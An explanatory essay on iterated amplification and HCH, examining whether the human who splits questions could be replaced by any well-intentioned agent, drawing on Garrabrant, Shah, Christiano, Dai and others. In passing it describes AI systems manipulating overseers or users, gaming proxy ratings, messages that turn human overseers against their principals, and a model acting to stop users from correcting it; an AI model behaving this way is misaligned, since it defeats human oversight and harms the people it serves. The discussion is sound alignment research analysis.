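# Who can break up the problems in iterated amplification: humans only, or any well-intentioned agent?

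## How iterated amplification works and what the human does in it

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. An agent called the decomposer splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI model answer those, and the decomposer combines the answers. A new model then learns to give the combined answer in one step, and the process repeats with that model. In the standard version, the decomposer is a human, but researchers disagree about whether it has to be.

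*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), written largely at the AI company OpenAI, gives the fullest technical description of iterated amplification. Other writers call the scheme iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

### The missing training signal

A machine learning system improves by getting feedback, which someone or something has to provide. In Go, a program can easily do this by checking who won. No such program exists for labelling photographs or driving a car well, but people can demonstrate these tasks or judge attempts at them. Christiano and colleagues are interested in harder tasks, such as setting economic policy, managing the security of a large computer network, or designing a city's transit system. One person can't do these tasks, or take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting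 to see the results is possible in principle, but learning from the long-term health of transit systems would mean waiting about ten years for each data point.

The usual workaround is a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what one wants. For example, user-reported satisfaction might stand in for long-term benefit to society. But a capable system that maximises this proxy may manipulate users or keep up fraudulent appearances if doing so raises the ratings more than helping people does. Iterated amplification is meant to avoid both the proxy and the ten-year wait by building the feedback for hard tasks out of the feedback that people can already give on easy ones.

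### Amplify, distil, repeat

The scheme has two operations. Amplification takes a decomposer and many copies of a weak model and makes a stronger but slower system out of them. Distillation trains a single, faster model to match that system. If H is the human and A(n) is the model after n rounds, then

A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

In the question-answering version, H reads a question Q and writes a subquestion, which a copy of A(n) answers. H reads the answer, writes another subquestion, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps, then answers Q. This process is Amplify(H, A(n)). Distillation is ordinary supervised learning. The next model trains on pairs of questions and final answers until it can predict the answer from the question alone.

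The first round looks unpromising, because A(0) starts out random and its answers are noise. H simply ignores them and answers whatever a person can answer unaided. So A(1) ends up as a rough imitation of H working alone on easy questions. In the second round H takes on questions that are somewhat too hard to answer alone, and splits them into easy ones. A(1) now gives sensible replies to those, and H combines the replies into an answer better than either could have produced separately. A(2) trains on these answers, and can afterwards give in a single step what previously took H and several copies of A(1). Those questions become the building blocks for round three. (The neat rounds are an idealisation. In the actual algorithm the steps run in parallel and one model keeps changing.)

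Each round needs to produce only a small improvement. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the combined system. The copies can work one after another, without the competing interests of a human team. The final model also doesn't have to keep H's way of splitting up problems. Each round uses only one layer of splitting, and the training data contain only the questions and answers, so the model may learn to answer with shortcuts that look nothing like the original breakdown.

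Because human time is expensive, the design also includes a second model, H′, which learns to predict what H would ask and how H would combine the replies. H′ then generates the training data. So even in the standard version, a model trained to copy a particular human makes many of the decomposer's decisions.

Amplification commonly works by splitting a problem into parts, but it does not have to, according to the textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. A person could also get better answers by working through a long series of drafts, each building on the notes from the last. The argument about who can break up the problems applies only when amplification involves splitting.

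### A ball, taken apart

A question from school physics shows the mechanics. How far does a ball thrown at 20 m/s, at 45 degrees, travel on level ground, and does air resistance matter? Plenty of people could answer this without help, so nobody would need iterated amplification for it, but it is small enough to lay out in full. A decomposer might proceed like this:

- How far would the ball go if there were no air?
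  - What is the formula? *Range = v² sin(2θ)/g. At 45 degrees the sine is 1, which leaves v²/g.*
  - What is 20² divided by 9.8? *About 41, so 41 metres.*
- How strong is air resistance at launch, compared with the ball's weight?
  - What kind of ball? *The question doesn't say. Try a baseball: 0.145 kg, 7.3 cm across.*
  - What does it weigh? *About 1.4 newtons.*
  - What is the drag on it at 20 m/s? *Half the air density (1.2 kg/m³), times a drag coefficient of roughly 0.4, times the cross-section, times v²: about 0.4 newtons.*
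- With drag of that size, how far does the ball go?
  - Given its speed and direction now, what are they a fifth of a second later? *Repeat about fourteen times, until the ball lands. About 34 metres.*

The indented questions are leaf questions, which means that whoever receives them answers them directly instead of splitting them further. Someone can work out the ball's speed a fifth of a second later without knowing why the question was asked. This approach, called factored cognition, solves a task through many small pieces of reasoning, each done with little knowledge of the whole.

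The decomposer then has to combine the answers, perhaps like this: "About 41 metres if you ignore the air. If it's a baseball, more like 34, so the air takes off around a sixth." The decomposer can't tell from the leaf answers whether a sixth matters. It matters to a fielder trying to reach a base, and perhaps not to someone deciding how far back to stand. The choice of ball also makes a large difference. For a table-tennis ball, the drag at launch is around five times the ball's weight, so the 41-metre figure is useless.

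Training builds the tree from the bottom up. A(1) learns the leaf answers from H. A(2) learns to answer the middle layer directly (the distance with no air, the strength of the drag), and A(3) can answer the original question in one step. For this to work, the training questions have to include the subquestions as well as the questions people care about. Christiano and colleagues leave it to the system's designer to ensure this.

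### HCH, the idealised limit

According to Paul Christiano, this process would converge to HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", if distillation were perfect and the rounds went on forever. He published the definition in 2016 and reposted it in 2018 under the user name paulfchristiano. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a human called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

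Nobody can build this perfect machine. It serves as a target, and paulfchristiano calls it the best way he has to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he grants that it has plenty of problems. A buildable version replaces the machine with a learned predictor of what a human would say after consulting that same predictor. Such a system can't be more capable than the predictor inside it, and he doesn't claim to know whether it would be as capable or would keep reflecting the human's judgement. He thinks a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to serve the human's interests. Both therefore depend on who the human, Hugh, is.

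There is a technical problem with the definition, and it's worth seeing exactly where it comes from. Let f(Q) be the machine's answer to question Q, and let H(Q; f) be what Hugh answers when he gets Q and can put questions to f. Then HCH is a rule f such that

f(Q) = H(Q; f) for every question Q.

An f of this kind is a fixed point, meaning that when Hugh uses it, his answers match its own. Nothing so far guarantees that there is only one. If Hugh is lazy and passes every question to the machine unchanged, then H(Q; f) is just f(Q), the equation becomes f(Q) = f(Q), and every possible set of answers satisfies it. A commenter on the post, cousin_it, raised a worse case, which would also be a fixed point: the machine returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. paulfchristiano agreed that when the chains of questions need not end, a whole class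 of solutions fits the definition, and that ruling out the bad ones takes work.

One fix suggested in the same discussion is for Hugh to ask only questions that are "smaller" than the one he received. Every chain of questions then ends, and Hugh can use the answers to smaller questions to answer larger ones. This works for multiplication, but it's less clear what makes one question about transit policy smaller than another.

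The other repair is to send a budget down with each question. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that has studied factored cognition, describes how this works. The person at the top gets a question and a number n, the number of calls to human workers that the whole tree may use. When she asks a subquestion, she decides how many of her calls can be used to answer it, and any unused calls return to her. For the ball, someone with a budget of 25 might give 3 calls to the range without air, 4 to the drag and 15 to following the flight, and have 3 left over. A worker who receives a question with no budget has to answer it alone. HCH is the case where n is unlimited.

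Ought wants budgets because a system that people can run has to do something definite with a finite amount of work, and ideally more work should produce a better answer. Budgets also deal with the fixed points. Answers with a budget of 0 depend on Hugh alone. Answers with a budget of 1 depend on Hugh and the budget-0 answers, and so on, so if Hugh's behaviour is definite, there is exactly one answer at each level. HCH is then whatever those answers settle to as the budget grows, assuming they do settle.

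None of this makes the answers good. A lazy Hugh with a budget passes the question down until the budget runs out, and the last copy gives the answer Hugh would have given at the start. Whether the answers are good depends on whether factored cognition works for the tasks in question, meaning that many short, separate pieces of thinking can add up to something that no single piece contains.

Opinions vary a lot about how hard a problem people could solve this way. Cousin_it asked what the hardest solvable problem might be with ten levels of people, ten queries each and a day per person. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of thinking, none of it longer than a day at a stretch. paulfchristiano guessed that it would be roughly as hard as getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass around references to material they hadn't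 read themselves. He added that it depends on the human and that most people are less optimistic. Cousin_it was one of them, arguing that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. Such guesses rest on the idea of a universality threshold, a level of ability above which an agent with enough copies and time could solve any relevant problem.

### What the letter H stands for

The H in the formula covers several jobs, and the ball question includes all of them on a small scale.

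The human's most visible job is splitting questions and combining answers. Somebody has to notice that the drag is worth comparing with the weight, and has to turn three partial results into one reply. This job seems the easiest to hand over. Christiano and colleagues expect that once the model is sophisticated enough, the human might delegate even finding a useful subquestion to it. In their experiments, a hand-written script split the questions. OpenAI said at the time that it hadn't yet used a human because that would introduce complications.

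H also supplies facts and common sense. In the first round the model has no knowledge, so whatever it learns about gravity or baseballs has to come from H or from reference material that H can look up. H also understands without being told that "level ground" means the height of the thrower's hand can be ignored, and that someone asking about "a ball" probably doesn't mean a balloon. A model already trained on most of the internet would have much of this knowledge, so H would have less to supply than in the textbook description, where A(0) is random.

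H also oversees the model in training. How much work this involves depends on how distillation is done. If the new model just imitates the amplified system's answers, H provides examples and does little real oversight. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training the model to score highly on it. The amplified system would then be grading a model that is being trained to score highly, so the system has to be hard to fool. After the first few rounds, H could not do this grading alone, so H coordinates a team of models and relies on them for most of the checking.

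The human's last job is to determine what counts as a good answer. Christiano and colleagues give this as their reason for having a human at all, since nothing outside the process determines which answers are good. They compare their method to AlphaZero, a board-game system in which a search procedure plays the part of amplification and a network learns to match the results of the search. In AlphaZero, the rules of the game determine who has won. A transit plan has no such rules, so somebody has to decide how to weigh cost now against cost in thirty years, or a faster line for many commuters against a lost bus route for a few. H never writes these decisions down as an objective. They are implicit in which subquestions H asks and how H weighs the replies, and the hope is that the model learns them along with the skill. If an external measure of quality existed, Christiano and colleagues say,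 nobody would need a human to propose the decomposition, and an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best.

The jobs are easier to separate for some questions than for others. For the range of a ball without air resistance, they separate almost completely, because a machine could do all the splitting and arithmetic, and a good answer is one that matches where the ball lands. For the transit plan they are hard to separate, because deciding to ask about a lost bus route already involves judging that the people who ride it matter. Whether the decomposer has to be human therefore depends on which of these jobs needs a human. Someone could consistently think that a machine could break up the ball question as well as any physicist, and that only a person can say what a city wants from its buses.

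## The view that any well-intentioned agent could do the decomposing

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suspects that the decomposer doesn't have to be human. In February 2021, he and Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed whether researchers should try to build AI systems that know little about people. Answering an audience question afterward, Garrabrant said that iterated amplification as intended "should work almost as well" if well-intentioned aliens replaced all the humans (*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, edited transcript, Bensinger, 2021).

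A person who breaks up questions is good at thinking, but also has a human language, upbringing and sense of what matters. An alien could be good at thinking without having the other three. If iterated amplification would work about as well with aliens doing the decomposing, it doesn't depend much on those human traits.

When Ben Pace, who was reading out the audience's questions, asked Garrabrant to repeat this claim, Garrabrant said that he might be wrong and that he had in mind a "steel-man" of iterated amplification, meaning the best version of Christiano's proposal he could construct. Earlier in the conversation, he had said he suspected that Christiano's own version, the one "in Paul's heart", doesn't depend on whether its parts are humans or capable aliens. He offered this as a reason to think that he and Shah hadn't done the proposal justice.

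Garrabrant also had a reason to hope the claim was true. He worries about human modelling, an AI system's representation of how people think and behave, because a system that models people well is hard to tell apart from one that is manipulating them. He thought that with twenty years of serious work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system trying to manipulate its overseer from one honestly carrying out amplification. If the decomposer contributes nothing specifically human, the model has less to learn about people in training. He told the audience that he liked iterated amplification partly because it seemed possible to do it without "the core of humanity" inside.

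Two years earlier, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) had listed iterated amplification among the approaches that build human modelling into their basic setup. They allowed that some of the technical results might carry over if a purely algorithmic system replaced the human giving feedback. To show why this would matter, they describe an AI system that plans transit for a new city, and people who check the plan and like it. If the system has information about transit but very little about people, their approval is decent evidence that the plan is good. If the system has learned what people approve of, the plan may only look good.

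### The argument in four premises

Garrabrant was answering questions aloud and never set his argument out in order, but his answers contain these premises:

1. The tree of questions and subquestions is there to make a system capable by a method that people can oversee.
2. Beyond some basics, the system's values come from the people who use it, and not from the agents inside it.
3. Skill at splitting up problems is not specific to humans.
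4. When a problem involves people, facts about people can enter the system separately from the splitting.

If all four are true, a human decomposer adds only the basics mentioned in premise 2, which is perhaps why he said "almost".

Solving a physics problem requires only the first three. An alien could ask every subquestion about the thrown ball, because none of them requires a view about human beings, and the person who wanted the answer decides what to do with it. Garrabrant said that no part of the system is supposed to bring human values into the solution of a physics problem, so well-intentioned aliens would still solve it.

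Social problems also need the fourth premise. For these, Garrabrant imagined a version of HCH made of both humans and aliens, in which the aliens do all the decomposing and the humans only answer the aliens' questions about social facts.

Suppose a choir's oldest member can no longer hold a tune, and the choir wants to know how to ask her to stop singing at concerts. The aliens might put these questions to the humans:

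- How do people feel when someone tells them they have lost an ability? *Often ashamed. Sometimes relieved that somebody finally said it.*
- Does it matter who tells them? *Yes, a lot. A friend is better than a committee.*
- What does a choir need apart from singers? *Someone to turn pages, and someone to look after the sheet music.*

The aliens could then suggest that her closest friend talk to her and offer her the job of looking after the music. This advice is sensible even though no human did any of the splitting.

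### Overseeing an alien's work

Garrabrant argued for using a tree of questions by contrasting it with an alternative in which developers search through a huge number of possible systems until they find one that solves the problems. He compared this search to running a large evolution. The resulting system might reason in ways nobody understood. Amplification instead gets its capability from a way of solving problems that somebody has demonstrated, so people can watch it and have some idea where the capability came from.

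He called this a "human-like method", and it isn't obvious that an alien's method would qualify. For the ball it probably would, because a physicist can see that comparing the drag with the weight is sensible, even if she wouldn't have thought of it. Noticing what an alien has left out is harder. If the aliens split a transit plan into two hundred reasonable questions, the reader has to spot the missing one, which may be so obvious to people that the reader assumes somebody has covered it.

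The questions also show only how the amplified system reached its answer. The distilled model may reach that answer in a different way, as Garrabrant himself pointed out earlier in the conversation, so someone could read every question the aliens asked and still not know how the distilled model works.

It is also somewhat unclear who does the overseeing. Garrabrant said that if he used iterated amplification on physics, he would have humans inside, overseeing the process, and then said that aliens could replace them. If the aliens also do the overseeing, the people outside have to trust the aliens' intentions, when the point of the method was that people could check. If humans keep overseeing and aliens only break up the problems, the claim is more modest and easier to defend. His mixed version of HCH is closer to this, since it hands over the decomposing but keeps humans involved, though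 only to answer factual questions.

### Two strawberries on a plate

The aliens first came up in the question session, in a reply to Donald Hobson, an audience member. Hobson thought the humans inside the system had a second purpose, which was to supply the values so obvious that nobody mentions them. His example was a request to put two strawberries on a plate, which doesn't rule out destroying the world in the process. A system that cared only about keeping the strawberries there might plan to remove everything that could knock them off, including people. A human decomposer wouldn't consider such a plan, and Hobson thought this kept the system's answer sane.

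Garrabrant partly agreed. He said that the individual humans provide the basics of human values, but the rest come from the people who use the system. He then said that aliens would do almost as well.

If the humans inside supply the basics, replacing them with aliens removes the basics unless the aliens get them some other way. "Almost as well" allows for a small loss, but in Hobson's example everything is lost except two strawberries and a plate. A well-intentioned alien may already have the basics, because meaning well includes not wrecking things that other people need, but then "well-intentioned" is a much more demanding description than it sounds. Asking may not help either, because Hobson was talking about values that nobody thinks to mention, and an alien who lacks them may not think to ask about them. Kumar and Garrabrant had made a related point in 2019, that explicit specifications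 of a task usually leave out some of the things people care about.

Christiano had already given a better reply before the conversation. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) quotes him arguing that an AI needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. He adds that a system with even a roughly correct picture of human preferences will ask its user what to do and won't manipulate the user, and that this behaviour eventually leads to the outcomes people want. If he is right, the basics of human preferences are easy to learn, and any alien that had met people could work out that they would object to dying for a plate of fruit.

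The argument is weaker for values that are obvious only to people. Suppose the cheapest route for a new transit line runs through a cemetery. An alien whose species doesn't bury its dead might see an empty field and, with the best intentions, plan to dig it up. The system's users might catch this when they read the plan, which is what premise 2 relies on. But no single user can judge a whole transit plan, so users will miss some problems.

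### A core that isn't specifically human

The definition of factored cognition doesn't mention humans, and AI systems might even be able to split problems in ways that people can't. OpenAI's experiments used a hand-written script instead of a human to split problems, but the script handled only problems that its programmers already knew how to split. It is harder to tell whether an agent must be human to have the general skill needed for unfamiliar problems.

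Earlier in the conversation, Garrabrant had supposed that there might be "some core of how to make decisions" that humans have access to but that isn't peculiar to them. They could use it without being able to write it down as a program, just as people can recognise a face without being able to say how. Developers would then have a good reason to use human decomposers, because humans would be a convenient source of something nobody could code. The model would learn how to think, but not necessarily much about people. An alien with access to the same core would be just as good a source.

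Shah agreed that this would follow, and wondered whether humans do have such a core. Garrabrant said he was uncertain and only meant to describe a plausible world in which they do. So premise 3 was a supposition in this conversation, and neither of them offered evidence for or against it.

Garrabrant then made a point that counts against his later claim about aliens. Suppose humans had a core skill for solving differential equations, and developers wanted to use only that. He said iterated amplification would still need more from them, because humans also have to do some overseeing, whatever the task is. He thought that overseeing would bring in "the richness of being human" even when the task had nothing to do with people. He didn't return to this when he proposed the aliens. The two remarks are compatible if the aliens only split problems and humans oversee, but they are hard to reconcile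 if aliens replace every human in the system.

Hobson raised a similar point, asking whether Garrabrant had in mind a system that starts from a chess program such as Deep Blue or one that learns from humans, since the second would obviously have humanity at its core. Garrabrant answered that he meant humans trained to follow a sufficiently reliable algorithm. Hobson objected that there would still be side channels, because even people who are just solving equations reveal something about themselves, for instance in which method they try first or where they make mistakes. Garrabrant accepted that such channels exist in theory and would be a worry in the limit. He thought a system might be able to watch for them, and might become very useful before they caused trouble.

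His answer depends a lot on the procedure. The more completely a set of instructions determines what a decomposer does next, the less it matters who follows it, and a human who follows strict instructions is already a little like one of the aliens. But instructions that settled everything would amount to a program, and if anyone could write that program for hard questions, developers wouldn't need humans or aliens. In practice the instructions will leave some choices to judgement, and premise 3 assumes that an alien would make those choices as well as a person would.

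Shah and Garrabrant also disagreed about how much there is to learn from humans. Shah thought that learning general reasoning from people would probably be the best approach in most cases, because it would be so much easier than rediscovering it by an evolution-like search. Garrabrant doubted that the way humans actually make decisions is much more useful than their ideas about how an ideal decision-maker would. If he is right, a lot of what a decomposer needs is already in textbooks on logic, probability and decision theory, where an alien could read it. Shah disagreed with Garrabrant, but said he wouldn't bet on it with any confidence.

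### English, and other facts about people

Hobson next objected that reading a textbook requires a language. Well-intentioned aliens wouldn't understand English, he said, and the system gets its understanding of English from the humans in it. Garrabrant disagreed and turned to the physics case, without explaining how the aliens would read the question.

Taken narrowly, the objection isn't very serious. Someone could translate the question or write it as equations. Today's language models learn English from enormous amounts of text before anyone asks them to split up a problem. Garrabrant could also treat language as something else the aliens learn through the channel for human facts, although they would need some shared language before they could ask their first question.

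More broadly, the objection is about everything a person understands from a request beyond the dictionary meanings of the words. Even physics questions involve a little human judgment, such as whether air resistance "matters" for the thrown ball. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that seemingly independent tasks reveal at least a little about the human motives behind them, and that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever designed them.

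Hobson's last objection was to the separate channel itself. He argued that, with no aliens available, the model would in practice learn from human decomposers, and Garrabrant seemed to be asking them to break up a social problem while pretending to know nothing about human societies beyond what was on a piece of paper. Garrabrant replied that it needn't be paper, and that thinking about social matters does need some interaction between humans. He then said he didn't know what he was saying. He admitted that the social case was "more complicated" than the physics case, described the mixture of humans and aliens, and repeated that he might be wrong.

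The mixture does answer Hobson, because nobody in it has to pretend. The humans say what they know about people, and the aliens really are ignorant. But it doesn't explain how the aliens would know what to ask. In the choir example, suppose the singer's husband died in March and she goes out in the evening only for rehearsals. This may be the most important fact in the case, and none of the aliens' three questions would reveal it. A human decomposer would probably ask how she was doing before working out who should talk to her.

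The aliens would hear about the husband if they added a general question, such as whether there is anything else they should know. But the human who mentions him would have picked him out as relevant from everything true about the singer, and deciding what is relevant is a large part of splitting up a problem. So for social questions, the two channels can stay strictly separate only if the aliens already know enough about people to ask the right questions. In his setup, Garrabrant doesn't say where they would have learned this.

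Joe Collman, another member of the audience, worried instead that a decomposer that cares about the world might not stick to the question it was given. This is a problem of motivation, and it would apply to both humans and aliens.

### What Christiano has said

Christiano doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the claim about aliens, and none of the ten comments under the transcript is his. The closest thing to a statement from him is Zhu's 2018 FAQ, which he endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views after asking for corrections to earlier drafts.

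Much of it supports Garrabrant's guess. Christiano's definition of HCH uses a human called Hugh, but Zhu says readers should picture a corrigible assistant in the boxes instead, meaning one that helps its users stay informed, in control and able to correct it. Zhu describes corrigibility as a property that "any reasoner could have (and not just humans)". Users should expect the assistant to reason in ways they approve of, even if it doesn't think as they do, reach their conclusions or find the same things obvious.

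The FAQ considers the complaint that such an assistant would "essentially still be an alien" and would get many details of human values wrong. Zhu answers that wrong details are tolerable as long as the assistant avoids major catastrophes, which people would plainly disapprove of. He responds to the worry that many subtle mistakes might add up to a catastrophe by saying that humans could make that kind of mistake too.

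Unlike Garrabrant's aliens, this assistant has learned a great deal about people, and it checks with them when it is unsure what they would want. Zhu suggests starting with a question-answering system trained on all of Wikipedia, able to answer new questions about social interactions as well as the physical world. Its developers then train it on human approval of what it does. An assistant like this could probably ask about the singer's husband, because it would have learned how being widowed tends to affect people. The FAQ therefore supports the claim that a decomposer needn't be human, but gives much less support to the idea that it could do the job with almost no knowledge of us.

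## The view that the human is needed

People who say that a human has to do the decomposing may mean any of three things:

- The human is the source of the skill. People know how to take problems apart, and nobody can write that knowledge down.
- The human is the trusted starting point. Each model gets its good behaviour from the system that trained it, so the process has to begin with someone trustworthy.
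- The human defines what a good answer is. With a different decomposer, the process would aim at something else.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, a developer might have a machine that breaks up problems very well and still want a human to do it, because nobody knows what the machine is trying to do.

### A skill nobody can write down

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned the need for human skill in an online exchange with Christiano in 2018. They were discussing a version of iterated amplification in which each human sees only a very small piece of the problem. Christiano wants the pieces small for security, because a long message might contain an argument clever enough to turn a cooperative person against the people she works for. Ten copies of her wouldn't help, because all ten would fall for it. In *Universality and security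 amplification*, Christiano calls such a message an attack and hopes that the simplest questions are too simple to contain one.

William Saunders, another participant, suggested training the humans and giving them a manual. Dai thought this would turn them into "human transistors", carrying out mechanical steps on scraps of information. He asked why someone who could write out the steps in that much detail wouldn't give them to a computer instead.

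Christiano gave two answers. The one he considered more important was that somebody may know a procedure that works but is far too slow to run, and amplification could turn it into something competitive. Dai pointed out that this is a reason to use amplification, not a reason to use a human. Christiano's other answer was that even a person who sees only small inputs has "much more expressive power than something hand-coded".

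Saunders gave the example of asking what a word means in a sentence. A person needs little preparation for this, but a program needs a dictionary. Dai replied that dictionaries exist and aren't expensive to make. Christiano then suggested phrases of up to ten words. A person can explain almost any meaningful phrase of that length on sight, but no dictionary could cover them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, and even if only one in a billion billion made sense, that would leave 10²² phrases.

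In 2018, this was a good reason to use a human. Today's language models can also explain unfamiliar phrases, a skill they learned from text that people wrote, so the decomposer no longer has to be human to have it. People's advantage in knowledge may be temporary too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work on simple methods for checking AI models' answers and found that the methods probably looked effective partly because the human evaluators had knowledge the models lacked. They note in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that this advantage shrinks as models improve.

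### What a translator can't pass on

Some skills are hard to explain even for the person who has them, and Dai's example was translation. A translator has learned from thousands of examples, and she can use this knowledge only by translating. She can't inspect it, so she can't divide it among other people.

Suppose an English letter that ends with "Will you come on Sunday?" is being translated into French, which has a familiar and a formal word for "you". Someone who sees only this sentence could ask how well the two people know each other, and might learn that they met in the spring, which doesn't settle which word to use. A translator who has read the whole letter may sense that they have become close, without being able to point to the line that shows it.

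Christiano accepts the problem, credits Dai with the example, and proposes to break up tasks anyway. No translator would look at a whole sentence, so translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and have to recommend a dictionary. He describes this as replacing the original human with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still reason about anything, and could learn what they don't know from books or human experts.

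Dai asked how this would work for a sentence beginning "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". It might mean that some of the undisciplined children fidgeted and others didn't, or that the undisciplined ones tended to fidget. Christiano's method was to cut the sentence in two at every possible point, list the meanings of each half, and ask which pairs of meanings fit together. He thought the system would have to go a lot deeper to find the second reading, and wasn't sure it could find it without searching a very large database, whereas a human reader might see both readings without searching.

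Dai worried that understanding a request and helping without taking control away from the user depend on the same kind of knowledge. Someone who sees only scraps of a request will take it too literally without noticing. He later said that the early agents in this scheme must think in "very alien" ways, because they lack human common sense, values and understanding of language.

This considerably weakens the case for human skill. If developers cut problems into tiny pieces for safety, the human answering them contributes little that one of Garrabrant's well-intentioned aliens couldn't. Larger pieces let the human use more of what they know, but might also let an attack through.

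Christiano leaves open whether the skill of breaking up problems must come from people. If amplification works well, he gives about a 50% chance that it uses an explicit core of reasoning that researchers understand, and a 50% chance that it uses "a messy core learned from humans". If researchers found an explicit core, they could write it down and wouldn't need a human to break up the problems.

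### Somebody trustworthy to begin with

The argument for a human starting point works like a proof by induction. Suppose that:

1. H is trustworthy.
2. H working with copies of a trustworthy model makes a trustworthy system.
3. Distillation turns a trustworthy system into a trustworthy model.

H ignores A(0)'s random answers, so A(1) learns from H alone and is trustworthy. A(2) learns from H and A(1), so it is trustworthy too, and so on. The argument can't start without a trustworthy H, even if the later steps work well.

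One reason to choose a human is that people partly understand how people think. Christiano told Dai that if humans do the work that makes a model of the world good, they understand how that work is done. The British government's AI Security Institute similarly describes this family of methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

Developers can also test the human before they start. Christiano imagines a thoughtful AI researcher who has heard about every problem that anyone can think of. Testers then look for questions that make her stop cooperating. He calculates that one tester writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would write about 200,000 a year, and ten testers about 2 million. He suspects that choosing questions with a little care would find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often as picking them at random. He therefore thinks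 testers could easily check the equivalent of 100 million random questions, and he would feel fairly safe assuming that many contained no attack. At 10³⁰ questions he would feel "pretty unsafe". Testers could put the same questions to a non-human decomposer, though they might find it harder to infer its intentions from good answers.

Learning from people also means that developers don't have to search through possible systems, a process Garrabrant compared to a large evolution. He told Shah that this search covers a richer space of possibilities and brings "more of a daemon problem", meaning a greater risk of finding a system that pursues its own goals. Shah saw this as a matter of degree. In his view, every bit of good decision-making that developers specify makes the search faster, and in iterated amplification they get "lots and lots of bits from the humans".

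This is a strong argument for learning from someone who can already reason. It favours humans mainly because developers have had nobody else to learn from. If developers understood and trusted a non-human reasoner as well as they do humans, learning from it would save them the same search.

The second assumption is probably the weakest part of the induction. Christiano told Dai that a "giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", and gave an example. A copy of the human asks what the user wants, and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks what behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions sound harmless, but if the description is slightly wrong, the best behaviour according to it may include stopping the user from correcting it. Christiano says that the human would need to know which kinds of question lead to this, as well as being sensible,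 and he expects that to go well only because he expects researchers to make progress on the theory.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight in several levels, with the aim of controlling a system stronger than the original overseer. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the system is 400 Elo points stronger than that overseer, and the success rate falls further as the gap grows. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten points out of eleven. These figures come from a model of oversight, not a test of iterated amplification, in which H also takes part in every round. They still suggest that starting with a trustworthy human does not guarantee that the final system will be trustworthy.

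### Whose judgment the answers express

Christiano's claim that HCH specifies "a human's enlightened judgment" gives the human a different role, as the person whose judgment is being defined. In an earlier version of the idea, the human was Christiano himself, and the result was his own considered judgment. The definition would still work with somebody else in his place, but it would define that person's judgment instead.

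Suppose a town can afford to open either its swimming pool or its library on Sundays. An HCH made of copies of a keen swimmer and one made of copies of a retired librarian could collect the same facts about costs and visitors and still disagree about which to open. An HCH made of aliens would give the aliens' considered judgment about what the town should do, though all three should agree on a factual question such as how far a ball travels.

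This is the hardest of the three claims to answer, because it doesn't depend on the human being better at anything. Even if a machine were wiser and more skilled than the librarian, its judgment wouldn't be hers. But the claim requires only that a human set the standard. A machine could break up all the problems while trying to work out what the librarian would decide after long thought, and her judgment would still determine whether it had succeeded.

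It's also unclear whether HCH gives a person's enlightened judgment. In a later discussion with Shah and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, one critic saw no reason to expect HCH to resemble a person thinking for a long time, and compared it to an infinite bureaucracy in which everybody thinks briefly. Shah replied that the resemblance needn't be literal, as long as a large team of non-experts could be as capable as an expert. Christiano said that "we don't know if all will go well", and that people presume good intentions in a person who thinks for a long time, but that this presumption doesn't automatically extend to HCH.

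Shah's reply is enough if HCH is a way of getting capable answers, but not if HCH defines which answers are good, because a bureaucracy of librarians could reach a decision that no librarian would endorse.

### Judging how an answer was reached

The human may also have to set the standard for the system's methods. Developers can reward a model for its results, or they can give process-level feedback on how it reached them. Shah pointed out that results can be fairly independent of humans. For example, anyone can measure how far a ball went. But he suggested that there may be no neat and correct way to give feedback on the process that is independent of humans. If so, the feedback will contain a lot of information about people. Garrabrant tentatively agreed, but noted that this was a stronger claim than his own.

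Some process-level feedback requires knowledge of human norms. Suppose two systems propose the same bus timetable, but one surveyed the passengers and the other read their private messages. The buses will run equally well, so objecting to the second system requires some idea of what people expect to keep private. An outsider can catch other faults without knowing human norms. For example, if a system finds the range of the ball by copying it from a physicist's notebook, an alien could object that the method won't work for the next ball.

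Shah said that developers could leave out this feedback by telling the humans to record only results or by using an automated reward. He thought the method would then resemble AlphaZero, and neither he nor Garrabrant was enthusiastic about it. For a physics system, he guessed that process-level feedback might multiply the amount of human information by ten, a number he said he had made up. For a sales or marketing system, he guessed it would add about 1%, since the task is already full of information about people.

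None of this requires the person who judges the process to also split the questions. A human could read an alien's work and reject the parts that break human norms, as long as she could follow it.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Humans make mistakes, and amplification doesn't necessarily correct them. Suppose a person answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If eleven such people made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right almost 99% of the time. But if they all get the same fifth of the questions wrong, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many people there are. Copies of one human are much closer to the second case.

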